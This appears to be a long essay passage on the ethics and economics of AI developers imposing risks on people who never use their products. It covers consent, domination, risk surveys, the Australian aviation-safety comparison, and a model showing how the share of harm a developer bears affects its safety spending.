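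The same reasoning seems to count against the product. If the company knew which two people would die, it could hardly defend their deaths by pointing to 50 or 150 dollars for everyone else, whoever the two were. But there is a 14 per cent chance that nobody will die, and if the company knew that nobody would, it would be right to go ahead. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle applies only when full information would never support the other choice. If each person's risk is independent, there is always some chance, however small, that everyone survives. Their argument therefore needs a further rule about which remote possibilities to ignore. They also say that their simplified cases do not involve imposing harm, since Teresa is only deciding how to help.

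The most serious objection to the ex post test is that it would ban nearly everything. Road traffic and construction predictably kill people, and few of those who benefit would lose anything as important as a life if these activities stopped. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that refuse to add up harms and benefits either end up adding them anyway or would forbid all ordinary risky conduct.

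Endörfer tries to narrow the ban by counting a harm only if it is foreseeable, which he takes to mean that each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1 in *n*, or that the chance of at least one victim is near 100 per cent. These definitions do not quite match, because a risk of exactly 1 in *n* gives only about a 63 per cent chance of a victim in a large group. The product clearly meets the first definition, but whether 86 per cent is close enough to certainty to meet the second is debatable.

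For injuries short of death, Endörfer allows a risky activity if the victims receive enough compensation. Lives saved can balance deaths. Ambulances may ignore traffic rules if doing so is expected to kill one person and save two, though some contractualists reject the use of numbers even when lives are at stake on both sides. By Endörfer's reasoning, a medical chatbot that caused two deaths and prevented five could be acceptable. For activities that offer only money or convenience, he largely accepts the ban, and suggests that aircraft should perhaps not fly over residential areas.

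Whether a risk crosses his threshold also depends on how the risk is divided up. If the company released its product separately in ten regions, each with 20,000 exposed people, the chance of a death in any one region would be about 18 per cent. No single release would make a death foreseeable, but the overall chance would still be 86 per cent. Contractualists can answer that they judge general principles, which cover all ten releases together. But then they must also count all flights and all building sites together, which would again prohibit ordinary activities. AI developers face the same choice of what to count together when they judge each model by its marginal risk.

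### Hansson's exception for a fair system

In Hansson's test, whether the presumptive right not to be put at risk may be overridden depends on what the exposed person gets in return, rather than on a fixed probability limit. Such a limit does not fit well with the idea of a right. As the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it is hard to see why a small chance of a large harm would not.

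In the simplest case, drivers exchange risks with each other, but people may also exchange risks of different kinds. You might live near a factory whose product I use, while I live near one whose product you use.

An exchange can be badly unfair even if those who bear the risk gain from it. Hansson describes a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore requires that a person's exposure to risk be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

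If the exposed people gain nothing, the product fails this test on its own. It might pass as part of a wider exchange, for instance if they used other products whose risks fell on this product's users. If the exposed people instead gain 150 dollars each, the product works to their advantage, and their net gain of 50 dollars equals the users' gain. That looks like a fair share, so Hansson's rule would probably allow the product despite the two expected deaths.

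The answer, however, depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system. A company could defend almost any risk by pointing to the benefits of modern technology as a whole, while few risks would be acceptable if each product had to leave everyone it endangered better off. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs more detail, presumably including what counts as equitable. Its main merit is that it requires the decision-maker to justify exposing a particular person to a risk, rather than only showing that the risk is worth accepting in general. An AI developer relying on the exception would have to show that Hausa speakers, for example, receive a fair share of AI's benefits, and could not just point to the total.

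### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians also add up benefits and harms, but they give more weight to those that fall on people who are worse off. If the exposed people are poorer than the users and gain nothing, the product's harms outweigh its benefits once harm to them counts more than 2.5 times as much as benefits to users. Setting a lower money value on the lives of people with lower incomes would have the opposite effect.

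Prioritarians also have to choose whether to give priority to people with poor prospects or to those who end up worst off. In the first case, they have strong reason to approve a product that brings poor people a net gain. In the second, they must give extra weight to the two expected deaths. At 150 dollars for each exposed person, the total benefit is 80 million dollars, so they would reject the product only if they counted the deaths more than four times as heavily as the gains.

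Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument about Adam and Bill works for prioritarians too. They also cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about decision-makers who rank policies by their expected value to society and always prefer a policy that improves everyone's prospects. It shows that they must give each individual's well-being a fixed weight, however well or badly off that individual is. Prioritarians give more weight to the well-being of the worse off, so they must give up one of these two assumptions.

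The extra weight prioritarians give is finite, so enough small benefits can still outweigh a death. If ten million users each gain $50 and the exposed people gain nothing, the deaths would have to count 25 times as much as the gains before the product became unacceptable. Prioritarians can reply that without a finite weight, their view would ban air travel. But the verdict depends heavily on the weight, which the principle of priority does not specify.

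### When someone else makes the decision

Whether the company, a government or the exposed people themselves decide, the expected number of deaths is still two, each exposed person's complaint is worth 100 dollars, and the chance of at least one death is 86 per cent.

How far a good prospect can justify a risk depends on whose interests are at stake and who is deciding. When only one person's interests are at stake, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle does not settle the choice. Someone offered 150 dollars to take a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would accept if she knew she would live and refuse if she knew she would die, so expected benefit is a reasonable guide. An agent whom people have asked to look after their expected interests may use the same guide, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that a stranger or a public official need not.

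Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to breast cancer screening. In 2009 an American expert panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected harms, such as distress and follow-up tests, modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Screening would still have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors should not advise a patient to act against her expected interests. But they think that public officials also have a duty of justice towards the women who end up worst off. It might therefore be right for officials to make screening less burdensome by moving money from services that give every woman a modest benefit, even if this slightly worsened each woman's prospects.

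An AI developer is not the agent of people who never use its products, because they did not appoint it and it profits from exposing them to risk. Hansson thinks risking another person's life to earn a fortune is morally different from risking one's own. The developer also has to estimate what the risk is worth to people it has not asked. Even a correct estimate would not be consent, nor would it free them from domination.

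A regulator can make the opposite mistake by applying the ex post test to the product that gives exposed people 150 dollars each. It would then deny 200,000 people a net gain, while its own staff would lose nothing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would reply that respecting people's autonomy requires deferring to them only on choices they have a right to make, and that Teresa may give away her own medicine as she thinks best. That reply suits a donor better than a regulator, because the regulator would be blocking a product that other people want to supply and use.

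## Consent and what exposed people say they would accept

A product can give 200,000 people a benefit worth 150 dollars each and expose them to a risk that counts as a cost of 100 dollars each. Every exposed person is better off, but the company never asked them. A surgeon who performs a useful operation without permission wrongs the patient even if it goes well, and the exposed people may have a similar complaint. A surgeon can ask the patient first, but a company that puts hundreds of thousands of people at risk usually can't ask them all, so philosophers have looked for something that could take the place of each person's agreement.

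### Four kinds of consent

A person gives actual consent to a risk when they understand it, are free to refuse it, and agree to it. Requiring such consent works well when a refusal affects only the person refusing, as in most medical treatment, but many risks from technology are shared. If a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, its developer cannot sell it to others without also exposing a person in Lagos who objects. Requiring actual consent would give every exposed person a veto. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people would then block one another until society reached a stalemate.

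In a large group, somebody will almost always use the veto. If each of the 200,000 exposed people were 99.999 per cent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. Some who did not mind the risk might also hold out for money. If a million users would each gain 50 dollars from the product, one refusal would cost them 50 million dollars in total. The company would also have to find everyone exposed first, and the developers whose models entered outside computer systems in 2026 could not have done that.

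Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from a person's behaviour. John Locke thought that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that, by this reasoning, a man who wakes up aboard a ship consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. *Dominating Risk Impositions* describes how, in March 2020, cleaners in Amazon's San Francisco offices complained that their contractors had sent them, without warning, into rooms that people with Covid-19 had used. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup said she would not have gone to work if she had known. Others kept working because they feared for their jobs. Workers who turn up for a shift because they don't know about a risk, or because they fear dismissal, have not agreed to it.

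Some chatbot users tacitly consent to the risk of wrong answers, because they know about it and can easily look elsewhere. But if a hacker uses the same model to steal a hospital's records, the patients have not tacitly consented to that risk, because they did nothing that could count as agreeing.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, and contractualist tests rely on a version of it. In the best-known thought experiment, people choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. Their choice depends heavily on what else they know. For example, suppose a product gives a million users 50 dollars each and costs 200,000 exposed people 100 dollars each. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that people would know their chances of being in each position. With a five in six chance of being a user, they would expect to gain 25 dollars on average,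 so they would accept the product. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that they would not know the odds and would make the worst position as good as possible. They would therefore refuse the product if the two groups were otherwise equally well off.

Harsanyi's version gives the same answer as cost-benefit analysis, since 25 dollars is the total net benefit of 30 million divided among 1.2 million people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that either version helps much with actual risks, because real people already know where they live and what they stand to lose. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected, more basically, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If people would have agreed to the terms, that is a reason to think the terms fair, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on them.

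Representative consent comes from someone with authority to decide for others, such as an elected legislature. It works for millions of people because no individual has a veto, and most countries use it to approve power stations and new medicines. But legislators answer only to their own voters. When California or the European Union sets rules for a model, nobody represents the model's users in Nigeria, and Nigeria's government may have little influence over the developer. Citizen panels could provide some of the missing representation.

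### Risk as domination

Even people who can vote may have no say in the risks they are exposed to. In 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, was testing a self-driving taxi service in Chandler, Arizona, where some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose father said that he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". The car did not touch the boy, and the family might one day have found the taxis useful, but in *Dominating Risk Impositions* the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue that the company still wronged the residents.

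The argument starts from a republican idea of freedom (unrelated to the American party). On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any moment. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such power arbitrary because its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and the people subject to it have no control over how it is used.

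Maheshwari and Nyholm say that someone who imposes a risk on others typically dominates them when three conditions hold: whoever imposes the risk has power over the others that they lack in return, the others depend on that person for their safety and cannot easily escape, and the power is arbitrary. They relax the condition of unequal power for cases such as two drunk drivers, who can dominate each other. They think all three conditions held in Chandler. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in states such as California. Engineers and state officials made the decisions, and no law required them to consult the people who used the streets.

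If this is right, a fair share of the benefits is not enough to make a risk acceptable. A company that has given each exposed person a benefit worth 150 dollars is still free to impose a larger risk next year. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore require that a system of risk-taking not dominate the exposed person, in addition to Hansson's condition that it work to that person's advantage. They would rather give exposed people a part in the decision, and the means to contest it, than rely on money alone.

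Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) use robotaxis to show that one product can dominate some people and not others. Passengers depend on the company for their safety, but they chose to ride and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. Traffic law limits what the company may do to them, and they can campaign for a ban, but otherwise the company decides how its cars behave around them. A chatbot's user is in roughly the passenger's position, while a patient in a hospital attacked by a hacker using AI is in the pedestrian's.

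On this account, power over risk isn't arbitrary if effective rules limit it and both sides know the rules, or if the exposed people have instructed somebody to decide for them and can hold that person to account. Neither condition requires everyone to agree, so both can be met for risks that affect millions of people.

Douglas and colleagues also think that developers' ethical responsibilities can keep dependence from turning into domination, as long as developers fulfil them. This seems too generous, because a kind master may fulfil his responsibilities and still dominate. A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it loosened its commitment to hold back dangerous models. Whether or not that change was wise, the people exposed could not stop it. A rule protects them from arbitrary power only if someone other than the company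 can enforce it.

### Does every public policy dominate someone?

Anyone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. A government that raises a speed limit endangers people who voted against it. If these are cases of domination, domination may be too common for the charge to mean much.

Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that everyday risks may involve some domination. They count this as one reason against those risks, but a reason that the benefits often outweigh. They also write that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. If benefits can outweigh domination, Waymo can argue that its tests will eventually save more lives than they endanger, and judging the tests again requires weighing benefits against risks.

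Pettit's definition gives a stronger answer because it concerns power that nobody can check. Voters can replace the legislature that raised the speed limit, courts can review its decision, and its members drive on the same roads. Those who lost the vote can campaign to reverse it. A Nigerian exposed to risk by a foreign developer has no vote on the matter and probably no court that could stop a release. By this standard, ordinary legislation dominates people far less than a private decision made abroad.

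Some public policies will still fail the test. Taking part does little to protect a minority that loses every vote. Domination also comes in degrees, and neither account includes a way to measure it. An official could therefore use the two accounts to compare procedures, but not to decide how much control is enough.

Prohibitions can also dominate people. A regulator who bans a medical chatbot without hearing from those who wanted it exercises unchecked power over their options. The charge of domination is weaker against a company that declines to sell the chatbot in their country, because it takes away nothing they already had.

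### What accident records reveal

Giving exposed people a say would be easier if decision-makers knew roughly what those people wanted. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from accident statistics instead of asking people. He assumed that society had reached a reasonable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so the statistics would reveal what people accepted.

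Starr calculated the risk of death per hour of exposure for several activities and compared it with each activity's benefit in money. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, by what participants spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, by their contribution to people's incomes. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

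The method treats deaths that happened as deaths people accepted. That would be reasonable if people had known the risks and had good alternatives. Many early smokers did not know the risks, and a commuter in a town without buses has little choice about driving. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that rate as a benchmark for nuclear plants. The rate doesn't show whether the people who died, or their families, thought the electricity was worth it.

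The same gap between use and approval appears with AI. Around three quarters of Australians told the consultancy EY (2026) that they had used or interacted with AI in the previous six months. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) puts that majority at 65 per cent. An analyst following Starr would count widespread use as acceptance, although many users would apparently prefer a different balance of risks and benefits.

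### Asking people directly

Surveys are the main alternative, as Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences*, their comments on Starr. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people connected with the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, surgery and bicycles. The participants judged the risks and benefits of each, and how much safer it would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, for the risk to be acceptable.

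The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance. The risks they saw in the 30 items had little relation to the benefits. But the levels of risk they described as acceptable were higher where the benefit was greater, so Starr was partly right about what people want, even though accident records are a poor way to discover it.

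The people surveyed also allowed more risk when it was voluntary, familiar or under the exposed person's control. Nine such characteristics could largely be reduced to two: how much people dread a risk and how poorly they understand it. In Slovic's later work with a longer list of hazards, people also saw the dreaded ones as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. When researchers asked a more varied group of Americans nearly the same questions almost forty years later, the ranking of risks had hardly changed, but dread had more influence and was more closely tied to lack of choice and control.

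These characteristics tend to occur together, which makes Starr's factor of 1,000 hard to interpret. A nuclear accident is less voluntary than skiing, but it is also less familiar, could kill many more people at once, and might harm those who gain nothing from the plant. People may object to any of these things, so a developer who responded only by offering an opt-out could miss what bothered them.

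Experts sometimes treat such judgments as mistakes about probability. That is fair when people fear a hazard mainly because it is new or much in the news, but less so when they care about control and fairness, which also concern philosophers who write about domination. An AI catastrophe would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable and perhaps worldwide, so on this evidence people would probably tolerate very little risk of one.

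### Australians and the aviation standard

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which 94 per cent of 933 Australian respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, a very strict standard. Only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

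The "4,000 times" in the title compares this standard with expert forecasts. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, and the number of deaths at about 150 a year. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 per cent, the lowest estimate, and 12 per cent. These risks are not directly comparable, because one is for a single flight and the other is for the rest of the century. Dividing 2 per cent by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, not 4,000.

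The ratio does fit a comparison of deaths per year. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths, which matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, if each carries about 330 people. Over the 75 years to 2100, that adds up to 45 million expected deaths. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe would produce that figure only if the catastrophe killed 2.25 billion people on average, more than a quarter of the world's population.

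The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the disaster. Forecasters often define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The same method would make AI about 1,500 times as deadly as aviation if the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth, about 820 million people, and about 15,000 times as deadly if it killed everyone. The forecast is also uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, five times Noetel's lowest figure.

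Even the lowest of these ratios is far above the aviation standard, so Noetel's broad conclusion holds if the forecasts are anywhere near right. But "4,000 times" is too precise. It compares recorded deaths with forecast deaths from an event that has never happened, and one crash of a full Dreamliner would more than triple the aviation figure. A yearly total also doesn't account for how many people use a technology, so a dangerous aircraft that hardly anyone flew would look safe.

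Another of Noetel's results also makes the 94 per cent figure look less firm. Half the respondents would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, so the other half would apparently accept that risk, which is 300,000 times the risk of dying on a flight. People who want AI to be as safe as an aircraft may accept much more danger once they know what they would get in return.

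The answers about delay also concern other people. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save about 37 million lives on average. A ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented if advanced AI would otherwise have saved over 3.7 million lives a year. Many of the people saved would probably live in countries with few doctors. The Australians were therefore choosing partly for people who might lose more from waiting, though they may not have thought of the question that way.

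### Higher trust in emerging economies

In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 30 countries, Australians were among the most likely to feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

People in many poorer countries are more positive about AI than people in richer ones. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 80 per cent of Indonesians but only 39 per cent of Americans thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

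These results suggest that people far from the decision don't always want more caution. A chatbot that gives imperfect medical advice may be an improvement in a village a day's journey from a clinic, even though it is a poor substitute for a doctor in Sydney. A regulator who applied the Australians' standard everywhere could keep such a tool from people who have good reasons to want it.

People may trust a product because they believe somebody has made it safe, which is different from being willing to take a known risk. A developer who responded to that trust by spending less on safety would be abusing it. Online surveys in poorer countries also reach mostly educated city-dwellers, who are likely to gain more from AI than people who seldom use the internet. The hardest people for these surveys to reach are those who are exposed to AI's risks without benefiting from it.

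National averages also hide differences between uses of AI. Australians and New Zealanders told EY that they were fairly open to AI acting alone on routine tasks it could reverse, but wanted more human control as the stakes rose. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, describes Japanese respondents who opposed AI in child-rearing because they thought it morally important for humans to do that work, an objection that a lower accident rate would not answer.

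### What survey answers can justify

Surveys alone can't establish how much risk people would accept, because the answers depend too much on the question. In the Lowy Institute poll that Xinhua reported, 65 per cent of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 46 per cent nine months earlier in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). Some questions also combine opinions that a decision-maker needs to distinguish. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who expects both great benefits and great dangers might choose the middle, as might someone who expects neither. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that analysts could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

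Surveys are better at testing what decision-makers assume about the public. A developer who says people want faster progress despite the danger has to explain why 80 per cent of Australians would support a ten-year delay. A regulator who says people in poorer countries need protection from AI has to explain why so many of them welcome it. In both cases the survey results are a reason to consult the people concerned before going further, and can help in choosing what to ask them about, such as control, fairness and the benefits they would give up.

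People do not consent to a risk by answering a survey question about it, and they cannot withdraw their answers when the facts change. Nor can their answers count as consent for anyone else. Even if 80 per cent of the 200,000 exposed people supported taking the risk, 40,000 would not. If a risk falls only on the user, a developer can explain it and let each person choose, so the majority's view need not bind anyone. If everyone must share the risk, some people will have to live with a decision they oppose, and they have a stronger claim to a vote, a hearing or an appeal than to being counted in a survey average.

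## Why decision-makers who bear little of the harm accept more risk

People with no say over a risk may still be fairly safe if the decision-maker would also suffer from a bad decision. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, but the pilot is on the same aircraft. An AI developer is usually further from the danger. It pays for safety measures itself, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on strangers and affects the company only through injury to its own people, lawsuits, lost sales or a damaged reputation. Economists would call the fraction of the harm that a decision-maker expects to bear the internalised share, which ranges from 0 to 1.

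### The developer's calculation

Suppose a developer can spend *s* million dollars on safety before a release. An accident would do harm, *H*, worth 10 billion dollars, and its probability is *p*(*s*) = 0.02e^(−*s*/10). Without any spending the probability is 2 per cent, so the expected harm is 200 million dollars. A developer with an internalised share of *a* chooses the spending that minimises

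*s* + *aHp*(*s*),

which is the cost of safety plus its own part of the expected harm. In millions of dollars this is *s* + 200*a*e^(−*s*/10). Setting the derivative to zero gives *s* = 10 ln(20*a*), and the expected harm that remains is 10/*a*.

| Internalised share | Safety spending ($ million) | Probability of an accident | Expected residual harm ($ million) | Spending plus harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
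| 1 | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 1 in 200 | 50 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 in 50 | 200 | 200 |

The three developers in the table know the same facts and make no mistakes. They differ only in the share of an accident's damage they would pay for.

Accepted harm rises as 1/*a* because each extra million of spending removes about a tenth of the remaining harm. The developer stops spending when its part of that tenth is worth no more than a million, which happens when its part of the remaining harm has fallen to 10 million. The total remaining harm is then 10 million if the developer bears all of it and 50 million if it bears a fifth. Halving the share doubles the remaining harm until the share reaches 0.05. At that share, the developer's part is 10 million before it spends anything, so even the first million isn't worth spending. At lower shares, the expected harm stays at 200 million.

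How much accepted harm rises depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for AI. If expected harm fell more slowly, as 200/(1 + *s*/10), a developer bearing all of the harm would leave about 45 million of it and one bearing a fifth would leave 100 million, so accepted harm would roughly double instead of rising fivefold.

A developer may also bear a larger share of the harm in one country than in another. Suppose half of the 10 billion would fall at home, where the developer bears 35 per cent of it, and half abroad, where it bears 5 per cent. If one set of safeguards protects everybody, only the average of 20 per cent matters, and the developer spends 14 million as before. People abroad then benefit from the courts and newspapers of the developer's home country. But if each group needs its own safeguards on the same terms, perhaps because a filter must be rebuilt for another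 language, the developer spends about 12.5 million at home and nothing abroad. The expected harm is then 29 million at home and 100 million abroad.

The model so far assumes that the developer pays the whole cost of safeguards. If it paid only part, its choice would depend on its share of the harm divided by its share of that cost, and this ratio can also be too high. A regulator's officials, for example, might expect blame equivalent to 1 per cent of any harm but bear only 0.1 per cent of the cost of safeguards, because companies and customers pay the rest. Their ratio would be 10, and they would demand 53 million dollars of safeguards. The last 23 million would prevent only 9 million of expected harm.

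Making a developer bear a higher share of the harm also does not always help the people exposed, because the developer can refuse to sell. A developer that bore all the harm would face costs of 40 million dollars, so it would stay out of a poor country where it could earn only 30 million, even if customers there would have gained 100 million. With a share of 0.2, its costs would be 24 million and it would enter. If the customers were also the people exposed, they would bear 40 million of expected harm but be 60 million better off than without the product.

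### Courts and assets

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, contains an unusually long list of ways harm to others might cost a developer money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that it treats catastrophes, job losses and rogue software agents as possible costs to Anthropic. He contrasts it with a register of AI harms he assembled with the charity Oxfam, which includes Kenyan workers traumatised by labelling toxic content. The prospectus leaves such people out, which suggests that Anthropic's managers expect little of that harm to cost shareholders money. The omission doesn't prove that the managers ignore these people, since a prospectus exists to warn investors.

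Lawsuits are the most direct way to make developers bear some of the harm they cause. If one injured person in four sued and won, and the damages covered 80 per cent of the loss, the developer would bear 20 per cent of the total loss. Both figures depend on what injured people can prove. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, a developer can argue that it could not have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do, or that a user who bypassed the safeguards broke the chain of causation. Nuclear operators, by contrast, remain liable for harm caused by intruders if their security was inadequate, according to Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) in *Catastrophic Liability*.

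American negligence law could in principle produce the right level of spending. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner lost despite following common practice, because a working radio would have cost little compared with the cargo that sank. A court that reasoned the same way would expect the developer in the model to spend 30 million dollars, and the developer would comply, since spending less would make it liable for the whole harm. But the court would have to know what the developer could have done, and Kierans and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose too little about their safety work for outsiders to judge. In early 2025, the European Union abandoned a proposed directive that would have made some claims easier to prove.

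Some liability rules even give developers a reason not to look for dangers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that if victims must show that a developer knew of a danger or recklessly disregarded it, the developer may be less exposed to liability if it doesn't investigate its model's outputs.

Whether people can sue depends heavily on how much money they have. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) deals with AI tools that give legal help, whose providers often limit their liability in the terms of service. Many people use these tools because they can't afford a lawyer, but they would need one to claim compensation. This problem is likely to be worse in lower-income countries, where courts that base damages on lost earnings will also award less for the same injury.

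A company that loses a lawsuit may be unable to pay the full damages. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed that firms have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what their assets could cover. If a start-up with $200 million causes a $10 billion accident, liability can make it bear at most 2% of the harm. In the model, a firm with that share spends nothing on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage for the effect Shavell described.

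Leading developers are much richer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money Anthropic has on hand at 131 billion dollars, enough to pay for that accident many times over. Anthropic could not pay for a disaster that killed a million people. At 10 million dollars a life, the harm would be 10 trillion dollars, and Anthropic's money would cover 1.3 per cent of it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The limit on what a developer could pay is the same wherever the victims live.

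Borders matter more when a company could pay for the harm it causes but foreign victims cannot make it do so. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant, but in 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the victims' claims back to India. The Indian government sought about $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. If the original claim was accurate, the company paid for roughly a sixth of the harm, though governments have reason to overstate their claims in such negotiations. A Nigerian injured by an American chatbot would face a similar obstacle, because a Lagos court's judgment is worth little unless the developer has assets in Nigeria or an American court agrees to enforce it.

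### Customers, journalists and staff

Customers can punish a developer faster than courts can. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz links to customers who disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. These customers were reacting to the quality of what they had bought, not to harm done to anyone else. Customers' influence also depends on how much they spend. A London bank can demand an audit before signing a contract, but a student in Kano on a free account brings in almost no revenue, and people who never use the product have no purchase to withdraw.

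Press attention is also uneven. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied American television coverage of about 5,000 natural disasters. They estimated that a disaster in Africa had to kill roughly 40 times as many people as a similar one in eastern Europe to have the same chance of being on the news. The gap could be smaller for AI, because an accident caused by a famous American company might interest American viewers more than a drought does. But a developer that worries mainly about headlines at home has less reason to prevent harm in Africa.

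Among the checks on a company's risk-taking, the conscience of its staff depends least on how wealthy the victims are. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 in protest at the danger of human extinction and urged others to reconsider their work. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a company has reason to listen to them. But a single resignation hurts the person who resigns far more than it slows the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* therefore proposes asking researchers whether they would sign a conditional pledge to stop work together.

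In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter seeking the means to slow development (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted to be able to hold every company to the same rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which required little sacrifice because the signatories were not asking either company to slow down alone. Coxon and the signatories were also worried about a danger that they themselves face. Employees can act only on harms they notice, and few of them are likely to read complaints in languages such as Hausa.

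### When developers are exposed too

If AI killed everyone, its developers and their families would die too, so they would bear this harm even without lawsuits or press coverage. This is a serious objection to applying the model to the worst risks. The developers' own exposure may also help explain why frontier safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes.

Being exposed to a harm does not by itself keep a decision-maker from accepting too much risk. An executive who dies in a global catastrophe suffers about one eight-billionth of the deaths. If she also bears one eight-billionth of the losses from caution, her two shares are equal, and she will choose the level of risk that is best for everyone even if she is purely selfish. If she loses much more from delay than other people do, she will accept too much risk.

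Suppose a project adds a 1 in 10,000 risk that everyone dies. If we value a life at 10 million dollars, the risk costs each person 1,000 dollars. A farmer who would gain 200 dollars from the project should refuse it, while a founder whose shares would rise by 50 million dollars should accept it, although both face the same danger. Founders and employees have large sums at stake. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Anthropic's possible stock market value at two trillion dollars.

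Decision-makers do not always accept more risk than the people their decisions affect would. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help to cure has more to gain from rapid AI development than a healthy, wealthy developer in San Francisco. If developers slowed down for their own safety, they could be too cautious for that patient.

Developers may also misjudge the danger. In the model, a company that bears all the harm but underestimates the probability of an accident tenfold will spend 7 million dollars and leave 100 million in expected harm, the same as a well-informed company that bears a tenth of the harm. A company that overestimates the probability tenfold will spend 53 million, the same as the regulator.

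Surveys do not settle how large the danger is or who judges it best. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers several questions about extinction. The 1,321 who received one version of the question about whether AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

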